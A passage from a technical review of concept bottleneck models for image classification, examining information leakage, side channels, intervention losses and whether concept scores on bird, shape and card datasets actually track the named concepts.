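The autoregressive model may do something similar while still predicting the attributes correctly. It gets all the attributes right about as often as it gets the species right (81.4% against 81.7%). A model could recognise the species, fill in the first few attributes accordingly and infer the rest from them. The attributes would then match the species-wide labels even if the model had not detected each one separately.

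Meaningless binary concepts can also help a head. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random boundaries through the space of digit images and defined each concept as the side of a boundary on which an image falls. As they added concepts, a head that received only the true yes-or-no values became better at telling odd digits from even ones. Heads that received probabilities always did better, and with enough concepts they approached the 99% accuracy of a network that received the pixels directly. In the four-cluster example of Lockhart and colleagues, by contrast, rounding a single score reduced accuracy to chance. Rounding is therefore a much weaker restriction when a head receives many concepts than when it receives one.

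### Side channels and concept embeddings

Binary scores lose accuracy when the concept list is incomplete. Havasi and colleagues compensate by adding a side channel of binary values that have no names or labels. When they trained bird models on only some of the attributes, 100 such values restored accuracy to the level of a jointly trained CBM, and correcting the named concepts still improved the predictions. But eight binary values are enough to encode the species, and 100 can hold far more information. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) object that side channels bring back leakage along with the accuracy.

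Concept embedding models have a less obvious side channel. For each concept, they compute two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent", mix them in proportion to the concept's score, and pass the result to the head. Even if a person sets "black wing" to a definite yes, the head receives a whole vector computed from the image, which may carry any information about it. On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues found a leak of 43.2% in such a model, compared with 35.0% in an ordinary network without concept training.

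Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, treat both designs as one family and measure how much these models rely on the side channel. Debot and Marra replace the side channel's output with values that don't depend on the image, for example by averaging over the values from the training images, and predict the label again. Their Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of images for which the predicted label stays the same, so a model that ignores its side channel scores 100%.

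Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even when adding two handwritten digits, a task where the digits themselves were the concepts and the side channel was unnecessary. Debot and Marra then added a penalty for disagreement between the predictions with and without the side channel. With this penalty and a flexible head, the model could add the digits accurately from the concepts alone. In a model with a linear head that predicted "young" from photographs of celebrities, the penalty moved much of the head's weight from unnamed values to concepts such as grey hair, while accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

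On the addition task, models with linear heads were either accurate and entirely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. Debot and Marra explain this with the example of a label that is true when exactly one of two concepts is true. No weighted sum of the two concepts can separate the true cases from the false ones, but a side channel can supply "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first", which a linear head only has to add. The side channel makes up for the simplicity of the head, since the concepts already contain all the necessary information.

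The Sidechannel Independence Score does not measure leakage within the concept scores, which Debot and Marra assume other methods have prevented. A linear CBM with random strings as concepts has no side channel, so it would score 100%.

### What follows for linear heads

If leakage is the underlying fault, a head doesn't have to be linear to use the leaked information. In the cats and dogs example, a linear head only has to subtract the tail score from the fur score. A non-linear head can do the same, and it can also decode information that a linear head can't, such as the alternating labels in the four-cluster example. Replacing a linear head with a flexible one therefore gives the model more ways to use a leak.

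A linear head can gain more from leakage than a flexible one, because leaked information can make up for the head's simplicity, as in the toy example of Bénard and colleagues. A flexible head needs leakage less if the concepts are sufficient for the task. But the choice of head also affects how easily a model can use leaked information, and the two effects can work in opposite directions.

The linear bypass may not always count as leakage, because the definitions compare each score with the true value of its concept, and "yeoxs" has no true value. If the string is treated as a concept with no content, all the information its score carries about the label is leakage, and the view applies to the linear result. But a label-free CBM is trained to match a vision-language model's scores for each string. If those scores count as the concept's values, a score that matches them exactly has no leakage.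 With enough strings, the linear bypass would still work, even with the extra term in the Minimal CBM's loss, because for concepts with continuous values that term's target is just three times the value.

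## The view that undeclared information is acceptable when the concept list is incomplete

Removing undeclared information can greatly reduce accuracy, as it did for the Minimal CBM on artificial scenes. In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga defends allowing such information. The paper argues that some leakage is harmful but some is necessary, and that a suitable training loss can make the necessary leakage harmless.

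### Concept lists that leave the label open

The argument starts from the observation that real concept lists rarely determine the label. If a list of animal attributes leaves out scales, a model limited to that list will struggle to recognise reptiles, however well it predicts the other attributes. In symbols, a list is complete if

I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0.

A concept list is complete when the image X reveals almost nothing about the label Y beyond what the true concepts C reveal. Concept labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need, so Espinosa Zarlenga expects most lists to be incomplete. In tests on the bird photographs, CBMs became less accurate as the list got shorter. The loss was greater for independently trained CBMs, whose heads can't learn to use leaked information.

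Espinosa Zarlenga also counts concept lists from language models as incomplete, because label-free CBMs are still less accurate than ordinary networks. This inference is weak because, in the experiment by Tapli and colleagues, the accuracy of linear CBMs fell short of the linear probe's by about as much with random strings as with GPT-3 concepts. The shortfall therefore doesn't measure what a list leaves out.

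The remaining premise is a value judgement that interpretability does not justify a large loss of accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga cites user studies in which people preferred accuracy. Someone who has to audit each decision might reasonably disagree, but those who accept the premise have to let information from outside the concept list reach the head.

### Two conditions for benign leakage

Leakage is benign, in Espinosa Zarlenga's terms, if it covers what the concepts omit and leaves each concept's own contribution in a part that an intervention can change. The simplest case is a hybrid CBM, whose head receives the concept scores S and also a block of unnamed units R. (In the general definition, each concept has an unnamed part of its own.) For a hybrid CBM the two conditions are

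sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localization: I(Y; Sᵢ | R, S₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ) for every concept i,

where S₋ᵢ and C₋ᵢ are the scores and true values of all the concepts except i. Sufficiency means that the unnamed units contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the true concepts. Localization means that each score adds as much information about the label, given the rest of the bottleneck, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts.

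Suppose four species are equally common. Two have black wings and two do not, and in each pair one species has a hooked beak and the other a straight one. The only concept is "black wing". Identifying the species takes two bits, and the true wing colour supplies one. Sufficiency requires the unnamed units to supply the other, so they must reveal beak shape.

If they reveal only the beak, an accurate wing score still adds one bit, and localization holds too. If they reveal the whole species, sufficiency still holds but the wing score adds nothing. Localization is meant to exclude this case, because the head could ignore the wing score, and correcting it would then have no effect.

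### The intervention loss

To encourage both properties, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss:

task loss + λ_c × concept loss + λ_int × L_int.

L_int is the task loss the model would have if a person set every concept to its true value. To compute it, training replaces the concept scores with the concept labels, leaves the unnamed units unchanged, and runs the head a second time. For a concept embedding model, this made training only about 10% longer.

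The link with sufficiency is a short proof. After the replacement, the head receives C and R. The lowest average loss that any head can reach on them is the remaining uncertainty about the label,

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

H(Y | C) depends only on the data, so training can't change it. Minimising L_int therefore maximises I(Y; R | C), which is at most I(Y; X | C). R is sufficient when the two are equal. The proof assumes the head is flexible enough to reach the minimum, which a linear head may not be.

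There is no such proof for localization. Espinosa Zarlenga instead appeals to simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simpler solutions first. While the model computes L_int, the head receives the true wing colour, so the unnamed units need to encode only the beak. Encoding the wing colour there as well would make the solution more complex. The copy would also be less reliable than the true value, which is never wrong, because its accuracy would depend on how well the network reads the photograph.

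One experiment supports this hypothesis quite well. Espinosa Zarlenga took an ordinary network with no concept loss, assigned 22 of its units to 22 bird concepts, and added L_int. Although the network was not directly trained to predict the concepts, those units reached a mean ROC-AUC of 80.79%. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing would give 50%.

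Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that L_int matters most when there are many unnamed units. With 500 unnamed units, accuracy rose strongly as they corrected more concepts if they used L_int, but stayed almost unchanged if they didn't. Their model also learns how concepts and unnamed units vary together, so correcting a concept can update the unnamed units too.

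### The test with 22 bird concepts

For the main test, Espinosa Zarlenga deliberately made the bird dataset incomplete. Its 112 attributes form 28 groups, such as wing colour. Espinosa Zarlenga kept a random quarter of the groups, which left 22 attributes, and the task was still to tell 200 species apart. Marcou and colleagues followed the same procedure and kept seven groups: bill shape, bill length, bill colour, head pattern, breast colour, wing shape and tail pattern.

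An independently trained CBM that used only the 22 concepts identified 47.61% of the birds correctly, while a hybrid CBM with 500 unnamed units and L_int identified 73.31%. Both had linear heads, and they predicted the concepts almost equally well, with mean ROC-AUCs of 93.90% for the concept-only model and 93.65% for the hybrid. The hybrid also responded to concept corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the concept-only model was with all its concepts corrected.

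Espinosa Zarlenga then compared the heads. For each species, the comparison took the five largest weights in each of two heads and counted how many they had in common:

| Heads compared | Average number in common |
|---|---|
| Two concept-only models with different random seeds | 4.45 |
| Concept-only model and hybrid with L_int | 4.31 |
| Concept-only model and hybrid without L_int | 2.01 |

The hybrid's largest weights could have fallen on any of 522 units, but they nearly always fell on the same concepts as the concept-only model's. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the two models use the concepts similarly, and asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

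### How much of the gap comes from missing concepts

Results from Marcou and colleagues suggest that most of the 26-point gap has a cause other than the incomplete concept list. They trained a linear head on the true concept values to see how accurate a model could be if it never got a concept wrong. They did the same for photographs of 50 kinds of animal, using only nine concepts, including stripes, flippers and paws.

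| Model | 22 bird concepts | 9 animal concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on true concept values | 84.91% | 76.20% |
| CBM with predicted yes-or-no concepts | 47.87% | 68.20% |
| Their model, with 20 unnamed units and L_int | 68.20% | 91.77% |
| Ordinary network | 64.77% | 92.50% |

For the birds, the missing concepts account for at most about 15 points of lost accuracy, while errors in predicting the 22 concepts account for about 37. The unnamed units therefore seem to help mainly by compensating for these prediction errors. This fits poorly with the definition of benign leakage, which concerns information that the true concepts don't provide. Since the 22 true values nearly determine the species, correct concept scores would have supplied most of the information about the species that the unnamed units carry.

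A longer list also helps with misread concepts, because the head can use some scores to compensate for errors in others. With all 112 attributes, the CBM with yes-or-no concepts reached 69.63%, slightly more than the model with 22 concepts and 20 unnamed units, but it needs five times as many concept labels.

The animal data are a better example for Espinosa Zarlenga's argument. On them, the model with unnamed units beat a linear head given the true concept values by more than 15 points, so better concept predictions alone could not have closed the gap.

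### What similar top weights leave open

Comparing the five largest weights doesn't show how much of a prediction comes from the unnamed units. A unit's contribution also depends on its value. The hybrid's concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but its unnamed units have no fixed range. Suppose five concepts each have a weight of 2, so together they can add at most 10 to a class score. If 500 unnamed units each have a weight of 0.1 and a value of 1, they add 50, though none has one of the five largest weights.

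The accuracies give a rough lower limit on the share of the hybrid's predictions that depend on the unnamed units. Without information from those units, the hybrid would probably be about as accurate as the concept-only model, since its concept scores are about as good. Its accuracy would then fall from 73% to about 48%, so at least a quarter of its predictions would change. The real share could be much larger. Debot and Marra's Sidechannel Independence Score would measure it directly, but Espinosa Zarlenga does not report this score.

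Debot and Marra point out that a model can use its concepts heavily and still get much of its information about the label from a side channel, so a strong response to corrections doesn't show that the information comes mainly from the concepts. The hybrid seems to use both sources, because its accuracy rises with corrections and exceeds what the concept-only model can reach.

### Whether corrections reliably help

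Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that a correction can do arbitrarily large harm even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

In their example, the correct output is C + bU, where C is a listed concept, U is an omitted one, and both are 0 or 1. Let b be 10. The unnamed unit records whether U differs from the model's prediction of C, rather than U itself. The head also receives that prediction, so it can compute U from the two.

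For an image with C = 1 and U = 1, the correct output is 11. Suppose the model wrongly predicts C = 0. U differs from this prediction, so the unnamed unit is 1. The head recovers U = 1 and outputs 10, which is off by 1. If a person then corrects the concept to 1, the unnamed unit is still 1, so the head computes U = 0, the opposite of the corrected concept, and outputs 1. The correction therefore increases the error from 1 to 10.

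The theorem refutes a stronger claim than Espinosa Zarlenga made. The position paper already notes that no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee useful interventions, because interventions also depend on the head. L_int would also penalise this model heavily, since the model's errors grow when the concept is correct.

The experiments by Verghese and colleagues are more worrying for the proposal in practice. They trained hybrid CBMs on 80 different lists of 50 bird attributes and corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the average task loss by 0.0198 without L_int and lowered it by 0.0019 with L_int. But in 91.2% of the orders, the loss was at some point higher than before the first correction. This matters because hardly anyone would check all 50 concepts.

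The harm was small. The largest increase along the way averaged 0.0054, enough to reduce a 60% probability for the correct species to about 59.7%. Adding a loss term that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse cut the average to 0.0004 and the share of orders with any harm to 51.4%.

However, the benefit was just as small, possibly because these attribute labels describe the individual photograph. In the 22-concept test, every bird of a species has the same labels, so each correction gives the head reliable information about the species.

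### Whether a partial explanation misleads

A user who sees only the concept scores and their weights may think they fully explain a prediction. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a leak-free model with an incomplete concept list can't explain everything either. If both explanations are partial, one might as well choose the more accurate model.

The reply confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining why a model made its prediction. With an incomplete concept list, a leak-free model's concept scores can't fully explain the bird's species, but they can fully explain the prediction, because the head receives nothing else. If the model mistakes a raven for a crow, the scores and weights show how. In the hybrid model, the cause of such a mistake may lie in the 500 unnamed units. The leak-free model is less accurate, but its predictions can be explained more completely.

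Some evidence suggests that omissions affect people's trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed 41 domain experts different explanations of the same model. Some of these led the experts to trust a model they otherwise found untrustworthy, and their trust depended mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender. These explanations were deliberately misleading, so an honest but partial explanation may have a weaker effect. Still, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), a user study of what people infer from information missing from explanations, cites earlier work in which people drew conclusions about a whole model from explanations of single predictions.

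With a linear head, a designer could reduce the risk by showing how much of each class score comes from the named concepts and how much from the unnamed units. Users would then at least know how incomplete the explanation is.

### Random concepts have no true values

This defence doesn't extend to CBMs with random strings as concepts, because it assumes that the list explains part of the label and the undeclared information explains the rest. Both conditions and L_int refer to the true value of each concept, which a random string lacks. Even if one counts the string as a concept with no content, sufficiency requires the undeclared information to explain the whole label, which makes the model an ordinary classifier with an irrelevant concept list.

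The strings could be given values, for example by using CLIP's scores as labels. Espinosa Zarlenga tested a similar approach with sensible concepts on CIFAR-10, using 143 concepts and labels from a label-free pipeline. L_int again made hybrid models respond strongly to corrections. But L_int only trains a model to use the labels it receives, whether or not they fit the concept names.

Suppose the concepts are 22 random strings, and a coin toss sets the true value of each string for each of the 200 bird species. There are about four million possible patterns of values, so every species almost certainly gets its own. A hybrid CBM could learn these labels by recognising the species, and L_int would train its head to use them. Correcting all 22 values would then identify the species of every bird. The model could have high task accuracy, high concept accuracy and a strong response to interventions,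 even though nobody could give the correct value of a string such as "yeoxs" for a photograph without first knowing the species.

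## Whether an accurate model's concept scores mean what their names say

High accuracy might still be evidence that the scores track the concepts when the names are sensible, because people can check whether a wing in a photograph is black. They have no way to check a score for a nonsense concept such as "yeoxs".

Koh and colleagues took a cautious version of this view, based on concept accuracy rather than task accuracy. They wrote that a low concept error suggests that the model's concepts match the true ones, and that interventions might therefore work. A footnote adds that a model that has learned a spurious correlation can still have high concept accuracy if the test images contain the same correlation. Two studies from 2026 show that both kinds of accuracy can be poor evidence that concept scores mean what their names say.

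### What makes a concept layer faithful

Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if its weights minimise the average concept error on the task's own images. Write z for an image's features, c for its true concepts and π_θ for a concept layer with weights θ. The weights of a faithful layer are

arg min_θ E[ L(π_θ(z), c) ],

where L measures how far the scores are from the true concepts, and E is the average over the images of the task. The class label doesn't appear in the formula, so task accuracy plays no part in the definition.

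They add that a faithful layer gives each image the expected value of its concepts, which for a yes-or-no concept is the probability that it is present. This holds only if the layer is flexible enough. A linear layer on a frozen backbone can meet the definition and still be wrong much of the time. For instance, if the backbone discards texture, the best possible layer gives every image nearly the same score for "striped" but still counts as faithful.

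The definition also doesn't specify where in the image a score must come from. If every crow in the data has black wings, a layer can reduce its error on "black wing" by recognising crows from their beaks. This is a minor problem for images of artificial shapes, where any colour can go with any texture, but a serious one for birds.

### Coloured shapes with a trained head and a fixed head

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduced Elements, a set of artificial images for testing interpretability methods against known answers. The researchers control each object's colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position, and which combinations form a class. Schmalwasser and colleagues used images with one object on a white background, such as a red striped square. The model sorts each object into one of 36 classes, and its concepts are the colours, shapes and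 textures. Its backbone is a small network already trained to identify such objects in images containing several of them.

They tested each concept layer with two heads. The trained head learned from the layer's scores, as in any post-hoc CBM. The fixed head applied the correct rule from concepts to classes, so it predicted a red striped square when the scores indicated red, striped and square. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the two heads should be about equally accurate.

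| What the concept layer learned from | Concept accuracy | Trained head | Fixed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Out-of-domain images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Task images, 25% of true labels wrong at random | 98% | 100% | 98% |
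| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO (VLG-CBM) | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Guessing would be right 2.8% of the time. (DINOv3 is an image model from Meta, and Grounding DINO is the object detector that provides VLG-CBM's labels.)

Every trained head was at least 99% accurate, so on this task a trained head's accuracy doesn't show whether the concept scores are right. If a layer consistently confused red with blue, only the fixed head would make mistakes, because the trained head learns to use whatever scores it gets, even random projections.

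The fixed head is a demanding test because it is correct only when the colour, shape and texture are all right. If errors in the three were independent, 21% accuracy would correspond to each being right about 59% of the time, and 4% to about 34%. With three or four options for each attribute, 34% is hardly better than guessing. The scores of VLG-CBM, the most accurate of the compared models on real photographs at NEC 5, were therefore sufficient to identify every object but almost useless as measures of the concepts they were named after.

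A fixed head can also fail even when the "striped" score rises in the presence of stripes. If all the "striped" scores are slightly too high, the head may call plain objects striped. Such offsets could account for some of the gap between the heads. Letting the fixed head adjust one offset and one scale per concept would show how much of the gap they explain.

Concept accuracy is a poor guide here too. The layer with 70% concept accuracy did almost perfectly with the fixed head, and VLG-CBM's layer, with 85%, did worst. One likely reason is that most concepts are absent from any one image. For example, four shapes, three colours and three textures would give 36 classes, and answering "no" to every concept would be right 70% of the time. If a layer's scores are all too high, many of its yes-or-no answers are wrong, but the correct colour may still have the highest score among the colours.

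Comparing a concept's weights with the weights that true labels would give is also not enough, because features often vary together, so very different weights can produce nearly the same scores. For the layer trained with random errors, the two sets of weights were nearly perpendicular (average cosine similarity 0.02), but concept accuracy was still 98%.

### Concepts learned from other images

Schmalwasser and colleagues identify two causes of unfaithful concept layers. One is a shift between datasets, which affects post-hoc CBMs that learn their concepts from images separate from the task images. "Striped" means the same in both sets of images, but stripes in an abstract pattern may produce different features from stripes on a small square. In the experiment, the layer trained on out-of-domain images was 98% accurate on such images and 77% on the task images.

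To estimate the damage, they use a bound from the theory of domain adaptation:

error on the task ≤ error on the concept images + d/2 + a sampling term + λ.

The term λ is the lowest combined error that a single layer can achieve on the two datasets. They argue that λ is negligible if the concept means the same thing in both. The term d measures how much the backbone's features differ between the datasets. They estimate it by training a classifier to predict which dataset a feature vector comes from. If the classifier is wrong in a fraction ε of cases, d is about 2(1 − 2ε).

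When the datasets are indistinguishable, ε is 0.5 and d is zero. When the classifier is wrong only 10% of the time, d is 1.6, and the bound allows the concept error to rise by 0.8. The error can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees very little. The estimate may still be useful for comparing concept collections, since its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9 across the four kinds of artificial image.

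They found a similar correlation, above 0.85, for the bird photographs and Broden, a general image dataset labelled for colours, textures, objects and parts. This evidence is weaker because two datasets allow only four pairings. They also had to match "upperparts" in one dataset to "body" in the other, which makes it less plausible that the concept stays the same.

Nicolson and colleagues show that a concept direction can easily encode features of its training images other than the concept itself. When the stripes in the training examples were all on the left, the direction could mean "stripes on the left". A direction for one concept could also respond to another, such as red. In a test on skin lesions, changing which images served as examples without the concept substantially changed what the direction meant. A post-hoc CBM uses the same kind of direction to compute its concept scores,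 so it has the same weakness.

### Labels with systematic errors

The other cause is that some of the labels are wrong, even though the images are the right ones. This affects models that get their labels from CLIP or an object detector. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that the pattern of the errors matters as well as their number.

Their argument follows from how a linear concept layer learns. For the usual losses, training without a penalty on the weights ends when, for every feature z_j,

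average of (prediction − given label) × z_j = 0.

A faithful layer meets the same condition with the true label in place of the given one. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the trained layer is faithful exactly when

average of (given label − true label) × z_j = 0

for every feature. If the backbone's features average zero, this means that the label errors must be uncorrelated with them.

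In their example of a harmful error, a labelling model marks "boat" whenever it detects water. A feature that responds to water then correlates with the errors, so the layer learns to give lakes a high "boat" score. More images of the same kind wouldn't help, because their labels would have the same errors.

Random errors do less harm, although they don't strictly meet this condition. If a quarter of the yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. The errors are negative on average when the concept is present and positive when it is absent, so they correlate with any feature that tracks the concept. But they only move the predictions towards 0.5. Images with the concept still get higher scores, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates the two groups, as the 98% in the table confirms.

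The correlation between label errors and features is also a poor way to choose a labelling model. It was lowest on average for Grounding DINO (0.142), followed by CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155), so Schmalwasser and colleagues conclude that Grounding DINO is preferable by this criterion. Fixed-head accuracy ranks the three in the opposite order, with 78% for DINOv3, 54% for CLIP and 4% for Grounding DINO. The correlations are probably too similar to justify choosing one model over another, and they don't reflect how large the errors are.

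### How far the shapes resemble photographs

CLIP and Grounding DINO learned mainly from natural images, not from geometric shapes on white backgrounds. Schmalwasser and colleagues say this is why Grounding DINO failed to detect most of the concepts, although it labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly. The 4% is therefore not an estimate of how well VLG-CBM would do on photographs.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared such labels with human ones on both kinds of image. On Shapes3D, another artificial dataset, 18% of Grounding DINO's detections were correct (its precision), and it detected 64% of the concepts present (its recall). On the bird photographs, its precision was 97% and its recall 90%. The bird figures may overstate the detector's accuracy, because VLG-CBM's usual procedure checks only the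 concepts listed for a bird's own species. If Debole and colleagues followed that procedure, the labels partly reflect the species rather than the photograph.

CLIP did much worse on the birds, with a precision of 53% and a recall of 58%. The label-free CBM, which relies on CLIP, still classified the birds better than VLG-CBM did, with an F1 score of 0.68 against 0.60 (1 is perfect). But its concept scores were far less accurate, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.25 compared with 0.79 for VLG-CBM. Guessing would give about 0.5, and an average so far below that over 112 concepts is odd, so the ranking of the two models is probably more reliable than the numbers.

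The label errors on photographs are also systematic. For the first 50 bird concepts, Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the errors of all three labelling models correlated with the backbone's features. They ran the fixed-head comparison only on the shapes, so the size of the gap on real photographs is still unknown.

### Bird labels that belong to the species

A different problem arises with the bird dataset, where a model can match the concept labels without detecting the concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens.

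Saralajew and colleagues first tested how well the species could be identified from the concepts alone. One online worker had originally marked which attributes were present in each photograph. The researchers trained three kinds of classifier on these annotations for the usual 112 concepts, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, identified 37.5% of the birds. Reported accuracies for CBMs on the same dataset are often above 70%.

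However, those CBMs learn from the species-wide majority labels, which assign the same 112 concept labels to every bird of a species. A model that recognises a crow can therefore predict every concept correctly from the species alone.

The species-wide labels agree with the workers' annotations on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Counting only the annotations that workers were certain of raises this to 84%. In nearly two-thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a concept that the species-wide label marks as absent. The majority vote removes differences within a species, such as those between males and females.

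A model that reported only what each photograph shows would therefore score about 82% on the species-wide labels, ignoring the workers' mistakes. The audited CBM scored about 95%. When Saralajew and colleagues compared its predictions with the per-image annotations, it was right 81% of the time, about as often as the species-wide labels are. We would expect this from a model that recognises the species and predicts its usual concepts whether or not the photograph shows them, so a concept accuracy near 95% is partly a warning sign.

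The contrast between 37.5% and 70% exaggerates the problem, because it compares per-image annotations with models trained on species-wide labels. With per-image labels, the same CBM identified 58.2% of the birds. This is still well above 37.5%, but the gap might have legitimate causes. A yes-or-no label for a brown wing omits the exact shade, which an image model can detect. A model that learns from thousands of photographs can also average out the mistakes of individual annotators.

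Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the centre of a reference band, not a ceiling. They accept that some of the extra information may be benign leakage, but they object to crediting the extra accuracy to the concepts without finding out where it comes from.

### Probes on the concept scores

To find out, they trained a linear probe to predict the species from a model's concept scores alone and compared its accuracy with the model's. If the model is much more accurate, it may be using information that the scores don't contain. They tested a jointly trained CBM and a concept embedding model (CEM), whose head receives a vector for each concept as well as its score.

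| Model | Labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on yes-or-no scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | Species-wide | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| CEM | Species-wide | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| CBM | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| CEM | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With species-wide labels, the gap was 3.6 points for the CBM and 7.2 for the CEM. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that even the CBM may depend a little on something other than its concepts. They also mention that the head and the probe were trained differently, which is a more likely explanation because the CBM's head receives only the concept scores. If so, other gaps of three or four points may not be evidence of a bypass either, and only part of the CEM's 7.2 points is good evidence of one.

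The evidence is much clearer with per-image labels. The CEM's gap grew to 15.3 points, while the CBM's shrank to 1.0. A probe on the CEM's internal vectors reached 68.6%, about the same as the model itself, so the missing information was in those vectors.

The small gap for the CBM shows that its concept scores contain information about the species, but it doesn't show that the information comes from the named parts of the bird. Rounding to yes or no hardly affected the probes under species-wide labels, because the correct answers already identify the species.

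### Smaller patches and joint training

Most concepts in the dataset describe a small part of the bird, but an ordinary backbone can use the whole photograph to score them. Saralajew and colleagues therefore replaced the backbone with BagNet, an image network whose features each depend on one small square patch. They scored each concept at every position and kept the highest score. These models learned only from the species-wide concept labels, and a linear probe then predicted the species from the scores.

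| What each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

The images are 224 × 224 pixels, so a 33 × 33 patch covers about 2% of the area. Different concepts can use different patches, so the 112 scores together cover more of the bird than a single patch does.

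Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the information about the species came from outside the local patch. The fall from 72% to 43% supports this, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. Small patches also make it harder to recognise a beak shape or a wing pattern, so the concept scores would get worse even if the model used only the relevant features. They acknowledge that BagNet may also differ from ResNet-50 in ways other than receptive field size.

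They also point out that 43% is close to the reference band around 37%. This closeness means little, because the accuracy keeps falling as the patch shrinks instead of levelling off near the band. With per-image labels, the model with 33-pixel patches reached only 25%.

Joint training had the opposite effect when the same 33-pixel model also learned to predict the species. The concept scores became more useful for identifying the bird, with probe accuracy rising from 43% to 55%, but concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%. This is cleaner evidence than the comparison of patch sizes because the backbone and the labels were the same in both cases.

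### Hiding the part that a concept names

A score that comes from a local patch can still come from the wrong patch. The dataset marks the positions of 15 body parts, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether each score came from a patch near the right part. They counted a patch as correct if its centre was within about 34 pixels of that part.

With species-wide labels, 80% of the patches for head concepts were correct, but only 21% of those for wing concepts and 18% of those for body concepts. The model often scored the wings and body from the head, which is distinctive in many species. With per-image labels, 59% of the patches were correct for the head, 39% for the wings and 46% for the body. For tails and legs, fewer than 10% were correct with either kind of label.

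They then blurred the part that a concept describes and measured how much the concept's score fell. For comparison, they blurred an unrelated part or a random area. Both models had learned from species-wide labels.

| Blurred area | Fall in score, 33-pixel model | Fall in score, CEM |
|---|---|---|
| The part that the concept describes | 0.437 | 0.034 |
| An unrelated part | 0.284 | 0.031 |
| A random area | 0.082 | 0.017 |

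The 33-pixel model's scores range from −1 to 1 and the CEM's from 0 to 1, so scores can only be compared within a column. Blurring hardly changed the CEM's scores, and blurring an unrelated part lowered them almost as much as blurring the right one. Yet blurring the right part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and someone reading the concept scores would see almost no reason for the change.

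The CEM's numbers may be small partly because its scores are probabilities, which barely change when the model is very confident. For example, a fall in the underlying value from 6 to 4 reduces the probability only from 0.998 to 0.982. But this wouldn't explain why an unrelated part mattered almost as much as the right one.

The 33-pixel model did respond, but often to the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores for those parts' concepts by only 0.135.

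Saralajew and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which the scores of label-free CBMs kept 87% to 90% of their value after the concept's region was deleted, so the problem isn't limited to models that learn from species-wide labels. They did not test interventions, but their results suggest why correcting a score could fail to work as intended. If the model's head has learned to treat the "yellow wing" score as evidence of a species, a person who corrects the score after inspecting the wing supplies a different kind of information.

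### Matching the labels and matching the picture

The bird models would probably pass the fixed-head test that VLG-CBM failed on the shapes. Koh and colleagues came close to running this test with their independent model, whose head learned only from the true concept labels. It identified the birds about as accurately as the sequential model. Saralajew and colleagues applied an even simpler rule to the CEM, rounding its concept scores to yes or no and choosing the species with the most similar list of concept labels. The rule was right 70.5% of the time.

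A layer can therefore be close to faithful to the species-wide labels, as Schmalwasser and colleagues define faithfulness, while its scores barely respond to the parts they are named after. Together, the two studies show that high task accuracy doesn't guarantee that the scores match the concept labels, and that matching the labels doesn't guarantee that the scores depend on the visible concept.

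They don't establish that accurate models generally have meaningless scores. On the shapes, the layer with true labels for the task images passed every test. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) reported a similar result in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* Their pictures showed three playing cards, the concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. They traced each concept score back to the pixels that contributed to it. When the cards appeared in many combinations, typically 70% to 80% of the positive contribution came from the right card.

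In another version, every hand of a given type contained the same three cards. For example, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so the model could not learn which was which. For most concepts, the contribution no longer came mainly from the right card. Concept accuracy was above 99.9% in both versions.

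## Which tests can tell a used bottleneck from a bypassed one

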